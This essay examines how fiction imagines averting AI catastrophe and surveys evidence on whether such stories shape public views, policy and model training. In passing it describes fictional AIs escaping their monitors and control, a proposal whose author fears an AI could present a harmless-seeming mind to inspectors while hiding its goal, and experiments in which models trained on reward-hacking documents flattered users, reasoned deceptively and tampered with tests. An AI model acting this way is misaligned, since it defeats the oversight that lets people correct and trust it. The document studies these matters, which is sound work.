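*AI 2027* spells out most of the long chain of conditions that its slowdown ending depends on. Novelists and film-makers usually offer a single hope and say much less about what it requires. Five hopes are common: the developer repents, someone builds in a safeguard in time, the machine is brought up well, a friendly AI restrains a hostile one, or people agree to hold back together.

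### Repentance and safeguards

Miles Dyson, who dies destroying his own work, is the clearest case of a developer who repents. His repentance can prevent a catastrophe only if it comes before the machine can act without him, if he controls the work, and if nobody else has the means to finish it. If Dyson had lived, he would have had to explain himself to his employer and the police, then keep refusing other companies' money for years. James Cameron never has to show this because Dyson dies the night he repents. Victor Frankenstein does have to live with his refusal, and his creature kills his friend and his wife in revenge.

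A safeguard lets the developer keep his machine. The traveller in *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* brings one from the future. Without a time machine, someone would have to invent it, test it on a weaker AI than the one it is meant to control, and have good reason to expect it to work on the stronger one. Even a safeguard built in from the start can cause the catastrophe, as Sledge's Prime Directive does in "With Folded Hands".

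### Bringing up a digient

In *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, the American writer Ted Chiang (2010) gives the fullest account of what a good upbringing would take. Ana Alvarado, a zookeeper whose zoo has closed, joins Blue Gamma, a company that sells digital pets called digients. The digients live in a virtual world, Data Earth, and start out knowing almost nothing. The company's philosophy is that experience is the best teacher, so it sells digients that can learn and leaves most of the teaching to customers. Ana trains the company's mascots, including Jax, who looks like a small copper robot. Her colleague Derek Brooks designs their bodies and faces.

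A hundred thousand people buy digients in the first year. But as the digients grow up, they become more demanding than most owners like, and those owners suspend them by stopping the program. Blue Gamma closes. Ana keeps Jax, and Derek keeps two pandas, Marco and Polo. They spend the following years on reading lessons, homework and quarrels. After one bad fight, Marco and Polo ask Derek to restore them to the week before so that they can forget it. He refuses and tells them to forgive each other.

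Chiang also shows people trying quicker methods. Researchers put copies of educated digients on private islands with plenty of books and run them at high speed, hoping they will build a civilisation. The first groups lose their skills and turn everything into a toy, and no later group does much better. A rival product, Sophonce, generates obsessive digients that can learn from software with little human company. One of them, Drayta, is excellent at puzzles and can talk about nothing else.

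Then Data Earth closes, and the newer virtual world that replaces it cannot run Jax, Marco or Polo. About twenty owners are left, too few to pay for converting the software. Ana approaches Exponential, a robot manufacturer that hopes to create superhuman AI. Its researchers like the digients but turn her down, because the digients have learned to think of themselves as persons and the company wants products, not employees. Another company offers Ana a job training Sophonce digients if she wears a drug patch that will make her love them.

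Binary Desire, which makes sex dolls, is the only company that offers to pay for the conversion. In return it wants copies of the digients, and it will alter what they enjoy and whom they love to suit each customer. Ana objects that they have never had a job or a romance and can't judge what they would be agreeing to. Marco wants to accept. He says that everything he likes now, he likes because Blue Gamma made him like it, and he doesn't see why this would be wrong. Derek, who is in love with Ana and doesn't want her to take the drug, signs a contract for a copy of Marco. He hides this motive from her, and she is appalled. The conversion goes ahead, and the novella ends with Ana telling Jax that it is time for his homework.

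Derek's signature is the nearest thing to a turning point, but more than a decade of ordinary evenings had already made Marco the person he is. Ana concludes that "experience is algorithmically incompressible", meaning that nothing can quickly replace what twenty years in the world can teach. No company in the story will pay for those years. Wolfe (2010), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*, thinks commerce is so central that Chiang could have called the book "The Lifecycle of Software Products". Gordon, in *Winsome Ghosts in the Machine*, sees Ana and Derek as trapped too, since the company has shaped their lives almost as much as it shaped the digients.

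Ana's conclusion looks weaker as a claim about skill than it did in 2010. Developers have since trained AI models on huge quantities of human writing in months, and the models program far better than Jax's friend Lolly, who remains a beginner. Ana may still be right about character. A test score doesn't show how an AI will treat someone who depends on it, and Ana knows how Jax would treat such a person only because she has lived with him.

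Even a good upbringing would protect people only if nobody could undo it later. Blue Gamma gives its digients a circuit-breaker against pain, but a vandal disables it in a stolen copy. Binary Desire expects to change a digient's affections within months. Chiang also keeps the stakes low. The worst Jax does is break a wall tile and a sculpture, so the novella doesn't show whether kindness learned from Ana would survive in a mind far more powerful than hers.

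### Breeding minds in a crystal

In Greg Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008), the developer is Daniel Cliff, a billionaire with no customers to please. He owns a crystal processor far faster than anything on the market. Over dinner, he asks Julie Dehghani, the AI researcher he most admires, to evolve conscious minds inside it. She replies that evolution "is about failure and death" and asks what right they have to inflict it. He says that if he doesn't do it, someone with worse intentions will. She asks how his project would stop that person, then leaves.

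Daniel hires Lucien Crace instead, known for a website that finds scientific excuses for eating unhealthy food. They fill a simulated planet with crab-like creatures called Phites and keep only the promising ones, once erasing ten million in an instant. To make language necessary for survival, they blight the crops, and hundreds of millions of tribes starve. One night Lucien reports that the Phites are talking. Daniel looks through a list of their topics, finds "grief", and orders an end to death.

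He means it, and he sells his shares in the company to pay for two more crystals. But he gives up only the killing. He stops the Phites from having children, because the crystals would run out of room, and he uses software called the Thought Police to suppress ideas he dislikes. Then the Phites improve their own brains and start using a language that the software can't interpret. After six months his linguists have made no progress, and he looks for an informer.

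Daniel chooses Primo, a Phite who has guessed that a computer might contain a whole world. He tells Primo that a war is coming and that he needs the Phites to grow strong and then raise him up in turn. Primo says Daniel was "ill-prepared" for the task he set himself and asks why he didn't leave it to his grandchildren.

Daniel gives the Phites control of a small laboratory in the real world so they can design a larger computer and have children again. He expects them to make him immortal out of gratitude. Within a day they overtake human physics, create a universe of their own and take the crystals with them. The resulting heat burns 60% of Daniel's body, and Lucien resigns. Drugged and happy in hospital, Daniel imagines owning a universe too, and thinks he will need workers in it.

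A reviewer quoted in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009) compares Daniel with Frankenstein and says that his creatures, the Phites, "find a third way". They neither serve him nor set out to destroy him. Everyone else on Earth had no say in the project and is safe only because the Phites wanted to leave.

In Egan's story, the best chance to avoid all this comes at the dinner, before any Phite exists. Julie's own robots play with coloured blocks beside human infants and learn from baby talk, much as Ana teaches Jax. She tells Daniel it would be better to take a thousand years and get it right. Her refusal keeps her out of the project but doesn't stop it, and her replacement has fewer scruples.

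Daniel also has later options that would not harm the Phites. He can freeze their world whenever he likes, and Primo suggests that he stop time until a bigger computer is ready. Daniel refuses because he wants the Phites to build it for him. His repentance fails because, although he regrets the deaths, he never questions his right to own the survivors. The safeguard also fails. The Thought Police watch for dangerous developments, but by the end neither they nor Lucien's physicists understand what the Phites are doing.

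### A friendly AI on guard

The hope that a good machine will restrain a bad one suits action films because it gives the audience something to cheer for. It requires a friendly AI that is about as strong as the hostile one and ready before the hostile one has won. People must also be able to tell the two apart. Finally, the friendly AI must keep opposing its rival even when both would gain more from a bargain, a condition that is not met in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

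If an AI is built to guard people against a dangerous one, someone has to restrain the guard. Kokoro, the rival AI in *Terminator Zero*, saves Japan and takes charge of its people. Vision in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* turns out much better, but his creation depends partly on a bolt of lightning from Thor, so it doesn't show how to make another. Vitalik Buterin's proposal to spread defences among many people and local authorities doesn't depend on one guardian staying good.

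### Agreeing to hold back

For an agreement to work, the parties have to know who is building what, notice cheating early and punish it. The agreement also has to outlast the alarm that produced it. The committee's caution in *AI 2027* doesn't last that long. In *WarGames*, the machine learns that nobody can win a nuclear war, but the governments that own the missiles don't sign any agreement.

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, a scholar persuades his country that machines will one day overtake people, and it decides to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. The parties settle on that number after years of arguing over whether to spare a mangle used by washerwomen. Civil wars follow. Butler is joking, but any real ban on dangerous AI would also need a line between what is forbidden and what is allowed, and some people's livelihoods would depend on where it was drawn.

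In the stories discussed so far, one person or a few friends make the decisive attempt far more often than a parliament or a treaty does. Exceptions include Butler and the sailors who make Walton turn back in *Frankenstein*. But these are stories about confronting a developer, so they were likely to favour individuals. Cave and colleagues' survey didn't cover interventions, so it can't show whether fiction in general does the same.

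### Prizes for a good future

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, offered up to $100,000 for hopeful visions of the future. According to its *Worldbuilding competition*, depictions of the future are "overwhelmingly dystopian", and the institute wanted entries that might inspire real projects. It received entries from 144 teams in 44 countries and chose 20 finalists.

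The rules set every entry in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI. The United States, the European Union and China had to be in a steady, if uneasy, balance, with no major war or global catastrophe before then. Each team wrote two accounts of a day in someone's life and a timeline from 2022 with two events and a statistic for every year. The teams also answered set questions and each made a picture, video or piece of music.

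A yearly timeline is a good test of a hopeful story because the writer can't easily skip the year in which things might have gone wrong. But the contest rules also take some of the hardest parts as given. Every entry had to start from the premise that the great powers had avoided war, and a story in which humanity agreed to put off AGI until 2050 would have broken the rules.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge reports in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) that a joint team including its researchers took second prize, behind an entry called "Bridging Demonstration". In the team's world, friendly humanoid avatars work as teachers, doctors and companions, and exchange information almost constantly with an AGI called Core Central (CSER, 2022). Jack Williamson's humanoids also have a central brain. The team says its world isn't perfect but AI is helping it in the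 right direction, which is close to what the contest rules required.

The main objection to sponsored optimism is that whoever pays for a story can choose its ending, which makes the story a kind of advertising. This would be a serious charge against a company that sells AI. It is weaker against the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about risk and whose 2024 contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, paid for works about the dangers. Anna Yelizarova, who spoke for the Institute in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), said, "We're not trying to push utopia." She wanted futures that people could work towards. Introducing a podcast about the eight winning entries, the Institute said that it endorsed no single idea and invited listeners to ask whether they would want to live in each world.

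These answers address the sponsor's motives but not what a contest for hopeful stories encourages writers to leave out. One finalist based his entry on a plan to read an AI's beliefs directly and ask what would happen if people released it. If it expected humanity to disappear, researchers could show its answer to world leaders, who might then agree to stop racing.

He later published his worry that an AI that expected the inspection might build a sincere, harmless-seeming mind for people to read, while a smaller hidden part kept its original goal and waited. He didn't know how to prevent this, but he still thought the plan worthwhile because it didn't have to prove any AI safe, and a single clear confession might frighten governments into acting. But he had left some of the worst risks out of the entry because he thought it irresponsible to discuss them in public writing.

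## Have these stories changed what people, governments or developers do?

The Future of Life Institute held its contest hoping that descriptions of good futures would inspire real projects. Critics who blame the *Terminator* films for public fear of AI also assume that stories change what people think and do. This is hard to check, because people who fear AI may have got that fear from films, or may watch the films because they were already worried.

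### What surveys can show

Many people learn about AI from films and television. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. About 40% said they learned about AI from films or television shows, compared with 45% who named social media and 42% who named television news and commentary. Only 13% mentioned using a product with AI in it. One American respondent said "it ALWAYS ends badly" in science fiction and asked whether nobody else watched it.

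The survey also asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. About three in ten people in Australia, Canada, the United States and France gave a worried answer, compared with 9% in India. These figures don't show whether the worried people were the ones who had learned about AI from films. The coding makes this even harder to tell, because a reply that mentioned Skynet or the Terminator counted as "futuristic", but the mention alone didn't make it count as "worrying".

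A British survey from the same period asked about particular stories. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), showed 1,078 people eight short predictions, four of them hopes and four fears, and asked whether they had heard each one, how they felt about it and whether it was likely to come true. Four of the eight are enough to show the pattern:

| Prediction | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
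|---|---|---|---|
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| We rely too much on machines, which replace us in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| We come to prefer AI company to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |

Only a fifth of respondents had heard the prediction that people might prefer the company of machines, yet it worried more respondents than the machine uprising did. This suggests that famous stories aren't the main source of fear, because the most familiar predictions would then probably be the most frightening. The comparison is imperfect because two of the predictions mistakenly overlapped, both mentioning relationships. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction, and the works they named were all films or television series.

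Nearly 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops. One of them thought governments were too weak to control "the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". That respondent could have been thinking of a fictional developer like Nathan Bateman or of a real executive in the news.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT. More recently, two-thirds of the public in a King's College London survey wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. In the United States, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* is more relevant to developers because it covers AI scientists as well as the technology. Americans judged AI scientists more harshly than scientists in general or climate scientists, and their strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences. Their opinion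 did not improve between 2024 and 2025. Victor Frankenstein's story would encourage this worry, but so would the news, and the researchers leave the question of whether media exposure causes such views to future studies.

Asking people what influenced them doesn't settle whether these stories changed their views. In *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026), 67.5% of 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India called science fiction films a primary influence on their views of AI. They may be right, but people often have little idea where their opinions came from, and a question about films prompts them to think of films.

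The best recent evidence of what people take from fiction comes from long interviews reported in *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026). Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering, half before ChatGPT appeared and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

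Students found it easy to imagine bad futures, and films were an obvious source. One described flames, people running away and a civil war against robots, then said it probably came from a film whose title he had forgotten. Another just said "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, such as better healthcare and more security. Most students didn't expect the films to come true, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might be real.

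Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so its images reach people who don't seek it out. Vicsek and Pinter think the shortage of hopeful stories limits what people can imagine, and so what they can demand from politicians. But they could have found the same shortage even if films had no influence, because a disaster has events to describe and a century of good healthcare has fewer. The student's civil war includes robots and victims but no developer whom anyone might have stopped.

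### What experiments have found

Only an experiment can separate a story's effect on its audience from differences in who chooses it. In the best-known experiment on this subject, from 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested whether science fiction makes Americans oppose autonomous weapons, as defenders of the weapons claim. They describe the experiment in Good Authority, a political science publication.

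Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, several of them about killer robots. To test whether a reminder of films like The Terminator turns people against autonomous weapons, half were asked this before giving their views on the weapons and half afterwards. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in hostility to the weapons, and calling them "killer robots" made no significant difference either. Carpenter had found earlier that the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" doesn't raise support for a ban, though it seems to affect how the media cover the campaign.

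People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. This is a correlation, and fans may differ from other people in many ways. But the most dedicated fans were even more opposed if they were asked the film questions first. Because the order was random, this difference is better evidence of an effect, though only in a small part of the population. The account in Good Authority lists which effects were significant but not how large they were. With about 500 people in each half, the survey could easily have missed a shift of a few percentage points.

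Being reminded of a film also has a much weaker effect than watching one. Appel and his colleagues showed people either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a comparison film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots, and people with a clearer understanding tended to connect such robots more closely with themselves. So a story can make a machine seem less strange, which critics of science fiction don't usually expect.

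Most of the newer experiments use material other than fiction. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 815 Americans before and after they read one of five packets of articles. Four packets explained AI neutrally, in wording that either did or did not make it sound human, and the wording had little or no immediate effect. The fifth, which 97 people read, contained published articles about catastrophic risks and substantially changed their opinions. This suggests that the content of a warning matters more than whether it describes a machine as "thinking", at least in a single sitting. HAL may still have misled viewers, because a two-hour film in which a computer speaks in a gentle voice makes it seem much more human than a few changed verbs do.

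Researchers have also studied people who hear the arguments in person. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, which asked the audience before and after the talk how great they thought the risk from AI was and how much priority it deserved. Such a survey can show whether opinions shifted during the talk, but not whether a shift would last. Without a second group that heard a different talk, it also can't show which part of the event was responsible.

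Worry also doesn't always lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that human extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise people. This suggests that a film about the end of the world may not bring many people out to protest. It may also explain why *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* spends so much of its time on teachers and a bereaved mother.

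Scenarios such as *AI 2027* attach dates to their warnings, but an experiment reported by ScienceBlog found that warnings about timing alone hardly changed the public's expectations of automation. A scenario can also make a distant danger feel near. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a similar effect by having people write personalised stories about the future with an AI's help. The stories made two long-term risks, neither of them from AI, feel closer, but they changed attitudes less reliably. Feeling closer to the risk went with a larger difference in views about satellites than in views about science funding, perhaps because people already had firm political opinions about science funding. If that explanation is right, a story about AI would be most likely to change the attitudes of people who haven't yet made up their minds.

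*AI 2027* has reached many people. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (ChanaMessinger, 2025) reports that a video about it by the careers charity 80,000 Hours had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time by December 2025, an average of a little over nine minutes per view. These figures don't measure what the viewers did next.

None of these studies isolates the effect of how a story portrays the developer, or of a plot in which somebody tries to stop him. They compare warnings with neutral articles, a robot film with another film, or heavy viewers with light ones. A better test could give two groups the same catastrophe, caused by a vain founder in one version and a committee in the other. Another could change only whether Miles Dyson listens to Sarah Connor, then ask participants whether warning a real company seems worthwhile. Such tests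 could use a measure from Hou and colleagues, who asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI itself by their responsibility for a harm. It is plausible that *Ex Machina* teaches viewers to blame one bad man, but these studies don't show that it does.

### Reagan's question

A story that leaves most of the public unmoved may still matter if the right person sees it. The best documented case is that of *WarGames*, which the journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructs in *Dark Territory* (2016), his history of cyberwar.

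President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms control, he described the plot to his advisers and some members of Congress. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the President thought.

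Fifteen months later, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government computers and communications. Some members of Congress disliked giving an intelligence agency influence over civilian computers, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 transferred much of that responsibility to a civilian bureau.

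There is strong evidence that the film influenced the President, who saw it, asked a question about it and got an answer from the country's most senior officer. The evidence that this answer led to the directive fifteen months later is weaker, because other events during and before that time could also have prompted it. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned about break-ins to shared computers in 1967, and the Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981. In the summer of 1983, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee became famous for breaking into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere. Without *WarGames*, the government would probably still have adopted a policy, though perhaps later and with less interest from the President.

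According to Kaplan, the film's two screenwriters asked Ware whether a teenager could plausibly dial into a military computer, and he told them it was possible. Ware's warning had been available for sixteen years, but it reached the President only after they put it in the film.

Reagan asked about the break-in in *WarGames*, and NSDD-145 deals with eavesdropping and unauthorised access. It doesn't cover McKittrick's decision to replace the missile officers with a machine, which is what makes the break-in so dangerous.

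Joe Biden is a weaker example. The Associated Press reported in October 2023 that at Camp David he had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI before signing an executive order on AI. His aide Bruce Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, he would have found plenty more to worry about in the film. But Biden was already concerned, and his officials had been working on AI policy before the film came out.

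### Vance reads a scenario

On 15 May 2025, the *New York Times* published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, in which the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*. Douthat's interview with Vice President Vance in Rome, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, followed six days later. Vance said he hadn't listened to the earlier episode but had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". He didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

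Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know. If America paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

In neither ending of *AI 2027* does China rule anyone through an obedient AI, and in the slowdown ending, the country that slows down comes out ahead. Vance seems to have taken the rivalry with China from the scenario but not its argument about misalignment. He may also have already had the rivalry in mind, since officials in Washington had been discussing new technologies in terms of competition with China for about a decade.

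Even so, a vice president was willing to discuss a pause as an open question when he could easily have dismissed the idea. It is impossible to tell from one answer how much credit the scenario deserves without knowing what he would have said a month earlier. The main difference from Reagan's case is that Vessey then had to find out the facts and report back to the President, whereas nobody had to act on Vance's answer in an interview.

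### Do warnings inspire the thing they warn against?

In November 2021 the writer Alex Blechman posted a joke on Twitter in which a science fiction author invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a technology company then proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. People now use the name for any product that seems to come from a dystopia.

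The joke is about developers who miss the point of a story, but a warning can also backfire in a less silly way. To frighten people about a machine, a writer has to convince them that somebody could build it and that it would be very powerful, and an ambitious reader may find that more interesting than the danger. Shelley anticipated this in *Frankenstein* (1818), where Walton asks Victor how he made the creature.

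The best evidence for a modern case is a February 2023 tweet by Sam Altman, which said that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky has spent most of his career warning about superintelligence. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

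Altman helped decide to start OpenAI, so he is well placed to know what influenced that decision. But he was teasing a critic, and it suits him to claim that even his opponents contributed to his company. If he is right, warnings can speed up what they warn about, but Yudkowsky's influence came mostly through essays, arguments and personal introductions, so this doesn't show that novels or films have the same effect.

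Altman's earlier writing fits his account. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book opens with a fable in which some sparrows decide to find an owl chick and raise it to work for them. One sparrow objects that they should first learn how to tame an owl, but the rest fly off to look for an egg. Ten months after his blog post, Altman helped to found OpenAI, which promised to develop AI safely and for everyone's benefit. He had accepted the warning and concluded that careful people should be the first to build such a machine.

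The same warnings also helped to produce safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose authors came from Google, OpenAI and two universities, set out practical research questions that the field still works on. They cited Bostrom's argument but thought it more productive to discuss ordinary accidents than extreme scenarios. Fiction more clearly influenced a smaller project, a set of safety rules for robots that Google DeepMind described in January 2024. The company said that Asimov's laws had partly inspired the rules. Asimov spent much of his career writing stories in which those laws go wrong, so it is unclear whether DeepMind heeded his warning or adopted the idea he was warning about.

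Nobody knows what Altman and the others would have done if nobody had warned them, so the two effects can't be added up. Google and DeepMind were already pursuing advanced AI before OpenAI existed. The 2023 count of AI films raises the possibility that male geniuses on screen also discourage women from joining the field, but it counted characters and didn't follow anyone's career.

Today's developers know the warnings well but haven't stopped. Fortune (2026) reports that in *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tells the director that "This train isn't going to stop" and that anyone who steps in front of it will get squished. This is close to Bateman's fatalism, except that Amodei says it with regret and warns about the dangers in public. He is also describing one person trying to stop the train, which leaves open whether developers could all stop together.

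### Stories as training data

AI models are also exposed to these stories, because developers train them on enormous collections of text that include novels, plot summaries and essays about AI takeover. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei mentions the possibility that stories about rebellious AIs could shape how a model expects to behave.

Experiments give this worry some support. For *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu and colleagues trained models on invented documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as either often cheating at its tasks or never doing so. The documents contained no examples of how to cheat. Models trained on the first kind flattered users and reasoned deceptively more often, and some occasionally tampered with the tests of their work. Ordinary safety training afterwards removed the worst of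 this behaviour but not all of it. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. The models chose misaligned actions more often when the mixture included extra documents about misbehaving AI, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not erase them.

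These models are much smaller than the leading ones, the added documents were artificial, and choosing an answer in a test is not the same as acting on it. Neither experiment measured how *R.U.R.* or *The Terminator* affects a real model, which is trained on them along with trillions of other words. If the results also apply to real models, they are a better argument for writing more about AI that behaves well than for suppressing stories about AI that behaves badly.

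Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, used fiction to develop rules for robots. They had a language model list 824 works, mostly science fiction but including 95 scientific books, and recall the moments when a robot or AI made an important decision. The model turned these into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, then wrote rules that would prevent the bad decisions. The researchers assembled those rules into lists of principles called "constitutions".

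People judged 264 answers to 51 questions, a small part of the set. The fictional machines' decisions agreed with human judgement 21.2% of the time. A current model agreed 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% with a constitution to guide it. When the researchers gave the model instructions designed to make it misbehave, the constitution raised its agreement from 23.3% to 92.3%.

The gap between the real model and the fictional ones is less reassuring than it seems. Writers make machines behave badly because the plot needs it, so 21.2% is a very easy score to beat. The researchers also kept only answers on which the human judges agreed, which leaves out the hard cases. The language model worked from memory and sometimes got the stories wrong. In its version, Skynet attacks to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it attacks because it sees humans as a threat to itself. Fiction can also supply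 poor rules. The rule drawn from *R.U.R.* forbids a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense", an exception that Radius could have used to justify the robots' revolt. The researchers say that their constitutions are for research and not for robots that need safety guarantees.

Every question in the set is about what the machine should do next, such as what WALL-E should do with a plant or whether Skynet should launch missiles. The method collects only decisions by robots and AIs, so it leaves out Domin's decision to keep the factory open and Forbin's decision to deliver a computer that nobody could switch off.
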